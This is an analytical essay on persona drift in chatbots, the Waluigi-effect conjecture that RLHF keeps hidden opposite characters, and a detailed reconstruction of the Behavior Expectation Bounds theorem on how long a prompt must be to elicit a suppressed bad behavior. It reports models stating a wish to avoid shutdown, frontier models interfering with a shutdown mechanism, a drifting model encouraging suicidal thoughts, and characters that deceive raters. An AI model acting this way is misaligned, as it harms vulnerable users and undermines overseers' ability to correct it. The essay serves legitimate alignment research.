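Researchers have since measured drift more systematically, usually as movement away from an assigned or default character. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B chatted with itself. They proposed that the model gives less attention to the original instructions as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). That paper also reviews work in which models gradually lose the behavior a user specified and return to their default responses.

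This kind of drift can go in the opposite direction from the one Nardo conjectured. If a user tells a chatbot to play a villain and it gradually stops following the instruction, it returns to its default character, the helpful assistant. Drift therefore supports the conjecture only if it moves the chatbot away from its trained character and toward one with reversed values.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift away from the trained character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions while playing 275 roles, and recorded their internal activations. They took the difference between the average activations for the default assistant and those for the fully played roles, and called this direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

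They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. All three models showed the same pattern with all three simulated users.

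The latest user message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. An attractor should instead keep a model in the opposite character once it has shifted there, whatever the user says next. But the test can't fully separate the two influences, because a therapy conversation tends to stay on therapy and the user's next message depends on what the model just wrote.

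A model can also move away from the assistant character without becoming its opposite. To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues began 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves roughly three quarters or more of the variation unexplained. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the model complied more often when playing the demon. When the researchers pushed the models to the far end of the axis, they mostly got mystical, theatrical prose rather than the opposite of a helpful assistant.

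The drift can still be dangerous. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the assistant persona during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range on the axis reduced the problem, which suggests that the drift contributed to it. Nardo's conjecture would explain this as a hidden character revealing itself, but a model that increasingly matched a desperate user's tone would produce the same result without a hidden character.

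Coding sessions can run much longer, and one session in the 2026 paper *ContextEcho* had 1,242 turns. *ContextEcho* measures drift by stopping a recorded session at 12 points and asking 25 test questions at each. A language model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Across 23 models on a representative session, and 57 sessions in all, drift was common but varied greatly by model, with average gaps between −0.15 and +0.83 points. Even the largest gap is less than a third of the scale. The score also measures only whether a model still talks like an assistant, so a model that became curt after a thousand turns of debugging would lose points even if it had not become malicious.

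*Drift No More?* (2025) examines whether drift keeps growing. In rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, drift leveled off, and reminders changed the level it reached. The response to reminders fits forgetting better than a permanent change of character. The leveling off is harder to interpret, because an average can level off even when some conversations have permanently switched to the opposite character. In the A/B example with unlimited memory, the share of conversations containing a B levels off at 50 percent, and if the opposite character says only B after its first B, none of those conversations recovers. To distinguish forgetting from a permanent change, researchers would have to follow individual conversations past the first bad reply, with a user who has stopped provoking the model.

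## Whether reward training removes hidden opposites or keeps them

The opposite character's prior weight limits how often a model that follows Bayes' rule can turn bad by itself, so a lot depends on what RLHF does to that weight. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that RLHF will fail to eliminate opposite characters that hide their values, and that it "might be making the chatbots worse". A later commentary on the post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, lists these two claims separately from the Waluigi effect itself.

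The first claim is about persistence and only requires RLHF to leave the hidden character intact, while the second requires RLHF to strengthen that character. Nardo moves quickly from one to the other and concludes that RLHF is "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to alignment. A commenter called this conclusion extreme and thought the discussion of RLHF was by far the weakest-argued part of the post.

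### Good ratings for a character in disguise

Nardo returns to the example of Bob, who may be hiding a love of croissants from the breakfast police. In RLHF, the raters take the place of the police. A Bob who is good at hiding stays in character by not confessing to them. He gives the anti-croissant answers they want and gets the same ratings as a Bob who sincerely dislikes croissants. Nardo concludes that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi".

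One commenter restated this using a model that starts out giving equal weight to three Mario characters: Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, who is an open villain. RLHF eliminates Bowser without favoring either of the other two, so each ends up with half the weight. The odds between Luigi and Waluigi haven't changed, so a user needs as much evidence as before to shift the model from one to the other. But Waluigi's share has risen from a third to a half, and in that sense RLHF has made the hidden opposite more likely.

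The size of this rise depends on how much weight the open villains held. If they held 90 percent, removing them makes every remaining character ten times as likely. If they held 5 percent, the hidden opposite's share grows by only about a twentieth. Developers usually fine-tune a model on good replies before RLHF, so most of the open villains should be gone by then and the rise should be small.

All of this assumes a hidden opposite that never slips into poorly rated behavior. Another commenter argued that each slip earns a low reward, which reduces the character's weight, so RLHF weakens characters roughly in proportion to how often they slip. Every opposite character would then lose some weight, but those that rarely slip would lose less. Over 100,000 rated replies, a character that slips once in 1,000 replies will slip about 100 times, while one that slips once in a million has about a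 90 percent chance of never slipping.

A character can behave well while being rated and badly later only if it can tell the two situations apart. Bob can because he knows about the breakfast police. But in ordinary RLHF the model only gets a question. As a third commenter pointed out, the reinforcement learning "is not part of the story", so the character has no sign in the conversation that someone is rating it. The commenter made an exception for future AI systems that know they are in training, and for those Nardo's argument is much stronger.

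Without such knowledge, the disguise has to depend on something that happens not to come up during training, such as a trigger phrase. RLHF would not remove a character like that, but Nardo does not estimate whether pretraining gives such characters any appreciable weight. One skeptic thought a sincere assistant was computationally simpler than a deceptive one, and so was about 90 percent confident that ChatGPT was not pretending when it went back to refusing requests in the middle of a role-play.

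### Why equal ratings give no advantage

The most detailed objection is to the second claim. One commenter described a character who behaves like Luigi for a while, then defects and rants about toaster ovens. This character would also get good ratings before defecting, but nobody worries that RLHF favors it. The commenter explained that it probably never appeared during training, or never wrote anything that set it apart from Luigi, so no feedback strengthened it relative to Luigi. Hypothetical ratings don't change a model's parameters. Anyone who thinks RLHF favors hidden opposites therefore has to explain how training strengthens them relative to the sincere character. Giving the hidden opposite some credit for every good reply isn't enough, because the sincere character gets the same credit.

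Nardo replied by imagining a population of 1,000 characters with different goals and traits. RLHF starts killing off the ones that behave badly, and the others see this and become deceptive to survive. Nardo offered this picture tentatively and told readers they could probably ignore it if it didn't translate into a mechanism.

Another commenter disputed the idea that surviving characters could watch others disappear during reward training and learn from it, arguing that a network contains no set of separate characters for training to choose from. In the commenter's view, training updates a single structure of beliefs, which might amount to 99 percent confidence in being Luigi and 1 percent in being Waluigi. If the learning rate is small, each update changes that structure only slightly.

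This answer refutes the population picture, but it doesn't rule out a causal path. A single network can respond well to every training input and badly to others, and the same parameters may control both responses. A path also exists if the training rewards the hidden trait directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective. They first taught it about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit them. That objective received its own feedback during training, whereas Nardo's hidden opposite receives none.

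### A circuit with an untested side

A commenter under Nardo's post proposed a way RLHF could preserve a hidden opposite without such feedback. Suppose part of the network computes a quantity X that is positive in every training conversation, and a circuit links positive X to good behavior and negative X to bad behavior. RLHF strengthens the circuit because the good behavior earns reward, but it never corrects the link between negative X and bad behavior. If a user later finds an unusual prompt that makes X negative, the model behaves badly. The commenter added that the reward model could contain a similar circuit and give reversed rewards in the same situation, which developers would notice only if they read every sample.

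A network with one parameter shows how this could work. Let x be a feature that is either +1 or −1, and let the output be y = wx, where +1 is good behavior and −1 is bad. Before training, w is 0.2, so the network responds weakly in both directions. Training it to output +1 when x is +1 raises w to 1. If x is now −1, the output is −1 instead of −0.2, so the bad response is five times as strong even though the network never produced it during training.

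The result changes if the network has a constant term, y = wx + b, with b starting at zero. When x is +1, w and b affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount, to w = 0.6 and b = 0.4. The output for x = +1 is again +1, but for x = −1 it is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, the same as before training. The conjecture therefore depends on how much a network relies on X to produce the good behavior, and a large network has many other ways to produce it. Training doesn't make it easier to turn x negative in either example, but in the first it makes the response to negative x strong, when before it was too weak to matter.

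The commenter had checked two parts of the idea. A reinforcement-learning agent that had learned to balance a pole on a cart while receiving an irrelevant extra input became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. In the smallest version of GPT-2, some neurons normally have only small negative values, but certain prompts can make those values positive.

Neither piece is an opposite character. Another participant objected that the opposite of competence in this sense is competent bad behavior, and that incompetence is only a lack of competence. An agent that drops the pole hasn't learned to do anything harmful. The proposer intended to look for a complete example but didn't have the weights of a model trained with RLHF. So the checks support the ordinary point that networks can fail on inputs unlike their training data. It remained a conjecture that the failure would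 be an organized reversal of the good behavior and that RLHF would strengthen it.

### What stated preferences can reveal

Nardo's experimental evidence comes mostly from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues. They used language models to write test questions, then compared the answers of models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. A commenter described the usual test as a yes-or-no question, answered in a single token, about whether the model would make a particular statement.

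A summary that Nardo quotes lists several worrying tendencies in the answers, including a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs and to give up short-term gains for long-term ones. According to the summary, most of these generally increased with both model size and the number of RLHF steps. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes the findings more narrowly. It links larger models to a stronger stated preference for preserving their goals, and more RLHF to a stronger stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

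In the comments, Nardo goes further and says the experiments show that RLHF makes characters more deceptive. But a deceptive character who wanted to avoid shutdown would have good reason to deny it. If a model openly says it wants to avoid shutdown, the trait isn't hidden, and raters could penalize the answer like any other bad reply. RLHF may have accidentally taught the model this answer, for example because a helpful assistant can't help anyone after it is shut down.

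Other answers moved in the direction the developers presumably wanted. The commenter who described the test noted that stated desire for self-replication fell with RLHF. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose, while Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism fell. If RLHF generally brought out the opposite of the intended character, at least some of these should have moved in the opposite direction.

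Such answers may also reveal little about behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how six base models and their aligned versions answered personality questionnaires. The aligned versions rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their ratings varied less from one attempt to the next. Han and colleagues then gave 12 aligned models behavioral tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a set of moral dilemmas that measures how readily a model gives in to a user's opinion. Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

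Prompting a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to users. This result concerns general personality traits, so it doesn't settle whether a model's stated wish to avoid shutdown predicts its behavior, but it does mean that the link has to be tested.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and similarly cautions that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate an objective of self-preservation. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation that measured actions instead of answers, in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. That behavior is more worrying than answers to a questionnaire, but showing that RLHF caused it would require testing the same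 models before and after RLHF.

A behavioral comparison goes against Nardo's view. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers made models broadly misaligned, and that the effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones. It reports no such difference for supervised fine-tuning.

Nardo's remaining evidence is preliminary observations by Janus, another LessWrong writer, which suggested that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into repetitive or otherwise fixed patterns of output. Nardo wasn't sure how closely this was related to the Waluigi effect. Commenters replied that the models in Janus's write-up had not been trained with RLHF, and that text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that had been, showed less of the problem than its predecessor when picking random numbers.

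### When a penalty teaches what it forbids

Nardo assumes that the opposite character is already in the model. A penalty might also teach a model something new, if the model has to learn what the forbidden text is to avoid it. Roger (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, using passwords that a model could not have learned in pretraining. Each password was a string of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26, and the model was Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

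Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then taught it to avoid 2,560 particular passwords after "regular", which it could do only by memorizing them. This step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred texts without a separate reward model. Finally, Roger trained the model to write 95 percent of those passwords after the word "reverse", while still penalizing all 2,560 after "regular". The other 128 passwords appeared only in examples that penalized them. Roger then measured how likely the model was to write those 128 after "reverse".

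The model did slightly better than chance over eight runs, giving each correct token an average probability of about 4.3 percent, which is 13 percent higher than the 3.8 percent expected from guessing. Roger measured this at the most favorable moment of the last phase, which biases the result upward, but random passwords measured the same way stayed just below chance.

The effect was also fragile. It appeared briefly during training, only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the list. Roger had to freeze half of the network during DPO because the model might otherwise have memorized the list in its last layers, where it couldn't use the information in any other context.

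So a model can learn forbidden text from the penalty alone, at least in a setup designed for it. Roger's accompanying post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, says the work "does not provide evidence for" the Waluigi effect, which concerns behavior learned in pretraining. It adds that jailbreaks usually bring out content the model could already produce before harmlessness training, so they probably don't depend on anything the penalties taught. The last phase of the experiment also rewarded the model for writing most of the forbidden list on cue, which a chatbot's alignment training normally doesn't do.

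A commenter under that post suggested more generally that a model may become easier to steer toward the whole group of forbidden things if it learns "these are the things to avoid saying" and not merely "don't say that". This is closer to Nardo's idea, but like the argument from traits, it works best for things that pretraining text doesn't contain.

Preference training can also backfire much more visibly. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the dispreferred one, but both probabilities can fall. Suppose a model gives two differently worded refusals a probability of 40 percent each and a harmful answer 20 percent, and the training data prefer the first refusal. Training could cut the first refusal to 20 percent and the second to 1 percent. The first would then be 20 times as likely as the second, as intended, but the harmful answer would have risen to 79 percent.

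*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead reduced its refusal rate from 74.4 percent to 33.4 percent. The training made the opposite behavior more common, but the model had already gone through alignment training, so this isn't a comparison with a base model. The paper traces the problem to pairs of replies with similar internal representations, and filtering out the training examples that contributed most to it effectively reduced the drop in refusals. This explanation doesn't involve a hidden character, and an ordinary test of refusals could detect the harmful answers.

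## The theorem that a long enough prompt brings out a suppressed behavior

At its optimum, RLHF with a KL penalty leaves a probability above zero for every behavior the model had before. Wolf and colleagues calculate how long a prompt has to be to make a very unlikely bad behavior nearly certain. Their main theorem gives an explicit length for any model that meets three conditions. For the parameter values they consider realistic, that length is a few sentences.

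### Scoring sentences and models

BEB starts with a separate scoring function B for each behavior, which gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). In an example from the April 2023 preprint by Wolf and colleagues, a sentence that calls the reader an idiot but urges them to see a doctor scores well on helpfulness and badly on politeness. A polite suggestion to stop trying to quit smoking scores well on politeness and badly on helpfulness. The theory takes these scores as given, and the theorem holds even if nobody can compute them.

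A model's expected score is the average score of the sentences it produces. With P for the model's distribution and x for a prompt, the expected scores before and after the prompt are:

B(P) = average of B(s), for sentences s drawn from P(s)

B(P | x) = average of B(s), for sentences s drawn from P(s | x)

Developers want B(P) close to +1. An attacker looks for a prompt x that brings B(P | x) close to −1.

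In the mixture picture, P is a weighted sum of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, and the expected scores combine with the same weights:

B(P) = α B(P₋) + (1 − α) B(P₊)

Suppose P₋ scores −0.8, P₊ scores +0.9 and α is 0.001. The model then scores 0.898, almost the same as its good component alone, so samples taken without a prompt would hardly reveal the bad component. After a prompt, the formula still holds, but the weights are no longer α and 1 − α.

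### Alpha, beta and gamma

The theorem's three conditions each involve one parameter.

The prior weight α must be greater than zero. When α is small, the ill-behaved component starts about ln(1/α) nats behind the well-behaved one.

The distinguishability β measures how quickly text from the ill-behaved component gives that component away. Let P₋ write k sentences, and call them x. The condition is that the next sentence's expected gain in nats, which is the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ after x, stays above β on average over all the texts x that P₋ might have written, however long they are:

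average of KL( P₋(· | x) ‖ P₊(· | x) ) > β, for every k ≥ 0

The condition changed between versions of the paper. The April 2023 preprint required a gain above β after every possible prompt, including texts that neither component would ever generate. Later versions require this gain only on average over text from P₋, a weaker assumption. The version Wolf and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 includes the case k = 0, where no text comes before. Another version states the condition only for k greater than zero. Read literally, that version doesn't guarantee a gain from the first sentence, so the theorem's prompt would need one more sentence.

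The badness level γ is a negative number that the ill-behaved component's expected score never exceeds, whatever the prompt:

B(P₋ | x) ≤ γ < 0, for every x

This condition is strict. For example, a hidden opposite character that behaves well until triggered does not meet it, because the character's expected score is high after most prompts.

### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for any margin ε above zero, some prompt brings its expected score below γ + ε. Theorem 1 states that every model that meets the three conditions has this property, and that a prompt of

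k = (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences is long enough. So some prompt of about this length makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. The prompt needs ln 1/α nats to make up the ill-behaved component's initial deficit. It needs another ln 1/ε to make the well-behaved component's remaining weight negligible, and ln 4 is a small constant left over from the proof. Dividing by β converts nats into sentences.

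The preprint gave the length only up to unspecified constants. The explicit formula comes from the later versions.

### The proof

The approach comes from research on in-context learning, a harmless use of prompts. A language model can often do a task on a new case if its prompt contains a few solved examples, even though its parameters haven't changed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that in-context learning must work when pretraining text is a mixture of distinguishable tasks, each with at least some minimum share of the text. In their analysis, the examples mainly identify a task the model learned in pretraining. They cite experiments in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely affected performance, as one would expect if the model uses the examples to recognize the task.

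All three also co-wrote the BEB paper, which replaces tasks with behaviors. A bad behavior with a small prior weight is like an obscure task, and bad sentences in the prompt are like examples of it. Wies and colleagues had to assume that consecutive passages within a task are approximately independent of each other, but the BEB proof doesn't need this assumption.

Suppose P₋ writes a text x of k sentences. The log-likelihood ratios of its sentences, each given the ones before it, add up, and by the definition of β each contributes more than β nats on average. Therefore

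average of ln [P₋(x) / P₊(x)] > kβ

The sentences can depend on one another in any way, because the definition of β already accounts for the earlier text. If the average log-likelihood ratio over all such texts is above kβ, at least one text must have a log-likelihood ratio above kβ. That text is the prompt, and it is more than e^(kβ) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

The prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. The ill-behaved component's weight after the prompt is

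w = 1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(x)/P₋(x)])

Since P₊(x)/P₋(x) is less than e^(−kβ), the well-behaved component's weight, 1 − w, is less than e^(−kβ)/α. This weight shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer.

The expected score follows the weights:

B(P | x) = w B(P₋ | x) + (1 − w) B(P₊ | x)

The ill-behaved component's score is at most γ, and the well-behaved component's is at most 1, so the model's score is at most γ + (1 − w)(1 − γ). Since γ is at least −1, this is at most γ + 2(1 − w), which is less than γ + 2e^(−kβ)/α. The last term is at most ε once kβ reaches ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 2, which completes the proof. Wolf and colleagues have ln 4 instead of ln 2 because they use a slightly looser bound than necessary. When β is 10, the difference is 0.07 sentences.

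The paper says its guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, and that longer outputs would need a score for the whole output. But under the theorem's assumptions, the same bound applies to every later sentence of the reply, as long as nobody interrupts, because a single component generates the entire text and the ill-behaved component has an expected score of at most γ whatever text comes before.

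The prompt in the proof is text from P₋, which has an average score of γ or less, so it is typically a passage of bad behavior that the model then continues. The theorem does not show that an innocent-looking question will have the same effect.

### How many sentences it takes

Let ln 1/α be 20, β be 10 and ε be 0.1. The values of α and β are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models. With ln 1/α at 20, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about 1 in 485 million. The terms in the bracket are 20, 2.3 and 1.4, and their sum, 23.7, divided by β is about 2.4. A prompt has to contain whole sentences, so three are enough.

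The table shows how this happens if each sentence adds exactly 10 nats. The last column shows the highest expected score the model could have if γ is −0.8, calculated by giving the well-behaved component a perfect score.

| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of the ill-behaved component (nats) | Its weight | Highest possible expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.000000002 | +1.0000 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.00005 | +0.9999 |
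| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.1000 |
| 3 | +10 | 0.99995 | −0.7999 |

The log-odds rise steadily, but the score hardly moves after one sentence and then collapses over the next two. Someone who tested this model only with one-sentence prompts would conclude that it was very safe. Wolf and colleagues derive the same shape for a simpler score, which is 0 for a bad sentence and 1 for a good one. The expected score after k sentences is then below

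1 / (1 + e^(kβ − ln 1/α))

This is an S-shaped curve running downward, and it passes one half when k equals (ln 1/α)/β, which in the example is two sentences.

Doubling ln 1/α to 40 squares α, which cuts the ill-behaved component's weight by a factor of 485 million, from 1 in 485 million to about 1 in 235 quadrillion. The bracket becomes 43.7 and the length 4.4, so five sentences are enough, only two more than before.

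The length grows so slowly because each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by at least e^β, which is about 22,000 when β is 10. Overcoming a factor of 1/α takes log(1/α)/β such multiplications, where log is the natural logarithm. Training that makes the ill-behaved component ten times rarer therefore adds only 0.23 sentences to the theorem's prompt. To lengthen that prompt to 100 sentences, training would have to reduce α to about 10^(−433).

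Demanding a more complete change of behavior adds little to the prompt length the attacker needs, for the same reason. With ln 1/α back at 20, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the length from 2.4 to 2.8 sentences, and both round up to three.

The length is much more sensitive to β, since halving β doubles it. A rare behavior can therefore be easier to bring out than a common one if it is distinctive enough. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues apply this to personas, meaning components that each have their own mixture of good and bad behaviors. Suppose a famous villain has an ln 1/α of 40 and a β of 20, while generally bad text has an ln 1/α of 20 but a β of only 4. The formula gives three sentences for the villain and six for the generally bad text, although the villain starts out far rarer. (The preprint's own theorem about personas has further terms, one of which grows with the logarithm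 of the number of personas. Later versions leave personas out.)

Theorem 1 applies to both base and aligned models, each with its own α and β. Ignoring small constants, alignment training shortens the prompt the theorem requires only if it increases β by a larger factor than it increases ln 1/α. The theorem doesn't determine whether this happens, so it shows only that the suppressed behavior can persist after training.

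### Why a length limit is not a guarantee of safety

The preprint suggests a defense. If a misaligning prompt has to be long, developers could limit how much text a user can enter, and they could allow longer conversations with a better aligned model. But Theorem 1 only gives a length that is *sufficient*, and it doesn't rule out shorter prompts, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in a later version.

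A prompt shorter than the theorem's can be enough. Suppose ln 1/α is still 20 and ε is still 0.1, and each sentence from P₋ gives either 2 or 18 nats of evidence for P₋, with equal chance. The average is 10 nats, so the theorem again gives three sentences. But an attacker can choose two 18-nat sentences, which provide 36 nats, well above the 23.7 required. The proof uses the average because that is all it assumes about P₋.

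The theorem neither proves nor rules out that a prompt shorter than its stated length can misalign the model. Proving that prompts below some length can't do so would require an upper bound on how much evidence any single sentence can provide. The preprint assumes such a bound for its results on conversations but doesn't use it to derive a minimum length for an attack.

### Most long samples work

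Theorem 1 shows only that at least one suitable prompt exists. If only one text among trillions worked, people might never find it. Theorem 5 therefore concerns how often a random text from the ill-behaved component would work.

An average is not enough for this, because a few texts with enormous likelihood ratios could raise it while most texts provided little evidence. Wolf and colleagues therefore add a condition called σ-similarity, which requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio of a k-sentence text to be less than kσ². The variance would equal kσ² if the sentences were independent and each contributed a variance of σ².

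The rest follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far below its mean. The log-likelihood ratio of k sentences has a mean above kβ. The chance that it falls below half of kβ is less than 4σ²/(kβ²). To keep this chance below δ, the text needs more than 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. And because the proof now relies on only half of the average evidence, the length from Theorem 1 doubles. A sample from P₋ therefore brings the expected score below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if its length is greater than both

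(2/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ)

In an experiment with a Llama 2 chat model, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about 20 and σ² about 50. If δ is 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the two lengths are 2.4 and 5 sentences. A random sample of six sentences would then work at least nine times in ten. Raising that to 99 times in 100 increases the second length to 50 sentences.

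Such figures can be very pessimistic, because Cantelli's inequality must hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. In the example with 2-nat and 18-nat sentences, σ² is 64, and the theorem requires 26 sentences to reach 90 percent. If the sentences are independent, four are enough, because they total less than 23.7 nats only if all four are 2-nat sentences, which happens one time in sixteen.

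The high success rate applies only to text drawn from P₋, the model's ill-behaved component. Ordinary users don't write by sampling from it, and nobody has direct access to it. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't give the chance that a conversation goes wrong by accident.

### Adding an aligning prompt

Developers often place an aligning prompt before anything the user writes, to encourage good behavior. Theorem 2 treats this prompt as text drawn from the well-behaved component, which gives that component a further lead for the attacker to overcome.

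The theorem needs an upper limit on this lead, so Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence from P₊ gives on average less than β′ nats of evidence for P₊. They also use σ-similarity, this time for text from P₊, and assume that P₋ is always likelier than P₊ to write any given bad sentence. Finally, the ill-behaved component must remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a bad sentence. If the aligning prompt has m sentences, the theorem adds the following to the length from Theorem 1:

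(β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

The last term accounts for one bad sentence at the start of the attack, which makes the two components distinguishable from then on. The guarantee now holds with probability 1 − δ, because a randomly drawn aligning prompt might be unusually strong.

With β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, an aligning prompt of ten sentences gives the well-behaved component an average lead of at most 300 nats, and allowing for chance adds 71. The attacker has to make up these 371 nats at 20 per sentence, which takes about 18.5 sentences. The opening bad sentence brings the extra length to about 19.5. If ln 1/α is 20 and ε is 0.1, the length from Theorem 1 is 1.2 sentences, so the total, rounded up to whole sentences, rises from 2 to 21.

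This addition grows in proportion to the aligning prompt, whereas the addition from reducing α grows only logarithmically. In this example, the attacker needs roughly one and a half sentences for every sentence the developer adds. The aligning prompt and the attack must also fit in the same context window. If the window is long, an aligning prompt that fills more than 40 percent of it leaves too little room for the theorem's attack. But a shorter attack may still exist, because 30 nats is the assumed maximum for a good sentence's average contribution, and a real aligning prompt may contribute much less. Real aligning prompts are also usually instructions written by a developer, which may not resemble typical text from P₊.

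The printed statement of Theorem 2 mistakenly has ln 1/δ where Theorem 1 has ln 1/ε. The proof uses ε, which must be right because the score has to come within ε of γ, and a prompt length that didn't depend on ε couldn't ensure that for every ε. In the example, δ and ε are both 0.1, so the mistake doesn't change the result.

### When the model answers back

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the text it conditions on. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an aligned model for a racist statement and gets a refusal. The refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component, so it makes further refusals more likely. The user's prompts have to outweigh the model's good replies as well as its prior weights.

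Theorem 3 states how much text this takes. It treats each reply much as Theorem 2 treats an aligning prompt. If the model gives r replies and one of them has a sentences, that reply adds

(β′/β) × a + (σ/β) × √(ra/δ) + 1

sentences to the total the user has to write. The r under the square root is there because the guarantee could fail at any of the r replies, so each one gets only a share of the permitted failure probability δ.

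With the same parameters as before, five replies of two sentences each add 7.5 sentences apiece, or 37.7 in total. Including the length from Theorem 1 brings the total to just under 39 sentences, and no single message needs to be longer than eight. The ten-sentence aligning prompt, which contains the same amount of good text, added only 19.5. Most of the difference arises because the proof allows for chance separately at each reply, although chance variations would partly cancel out over a conversation. The rest comes from the extra bad sentence the proof adds for each reply.

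The theorem can also overstate the prompt length needed because its proof treats every reply as text from the well-behaved component. Once the ill-behaved component becomes the more likely source of the model's replies, those replies add to the user's evidence.

The preprint includes a proposition, absent from later versions, that a misaligned model keeps an expected score below γ/2 until the rest of the conversation is about as long as the prompt that misaligned it. Bad behavior therefore tends to last in BEB, but it isn't permanent, as it is in Nardo's conjecture, because the well-behaved component's weight never reaches zero and enough good text can raise it again. That text has to outweigh the ill-behaved component's lead in nats, which is small if the prompt was only just long enough. In the table above, the lead after three sentences is 10 nats, which one good sentence could reverse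 if it were strongly characteristic of the well-behaved component.

### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also use best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies to each prompt and the user sees only the one with the best score. According to Theorem 4, this adds just (ln n)/β sentences to the prompt length from Theorem 1.

The user sees a bad reply only if all n replies come from the ill-behaved component, because any good reply would be chosen instead. The chance of at least one good reply is at most n times the well-behaved component's weight after the prompt. The attacker therefore has to make that weight n times smaller, which takes another ln n nats. With ln 1/α = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, choosing from 100 replies raises the required length from 2.4 sentences to 2.8, so three sentences are still enough. Choosing from 1,000 raises it to 3.1, so the attacker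 needs only one more sentence, while the developer has to generate 1,000 replies to every question.

However, the proof has a gap. When all n replies come from P₋, it treats the winning reply as an ordinary draw from P₋. The winner is the best of those n draws, so its expected score can be much higher than γ. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes a sentence with a score of −1 nine times in ten and one with a score of +1 otherwise, whatever text came before. Its expected score is −0.8, so it satisfies the condition on γ. Even if a prompt gave this component all the weight, the chance that 100 replies were all bad would be only about 1 in 38,000. The user would almost always see a good reply, and making the prompt longer could not change that.

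Theorem 4 does hold if every sentence the ill-behaved component can write after the prompt has a score of γ or less. A low average score is enough for Theorem 1 but not for Theorem 4. If the component usually but not always misbehaves, and the developer can score replies accurately, best-of-n sampling can be a far stronger defense than the formula suggests.

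## What the theorem assumes, and why nonzero probability is not enough

In the abstract of the BEB paper, Wolf and colleagues say that their proof holds within the limits of the framework and covers "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", where finite means greater than zero. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, they drop the qualification and claim more than the theorem proves, saying that a language model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt".

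### A model that no prompt can change

Suppose a hypothetical model writes a bad sentence one time in a million, whatever text came before. Bad sentences score −1 and all others score +1. The bad behavior has a nonzero probability, so it fits the description in the abstract. But the model's expected score is 0.999998 after every prompt, so no prompt can lower it.

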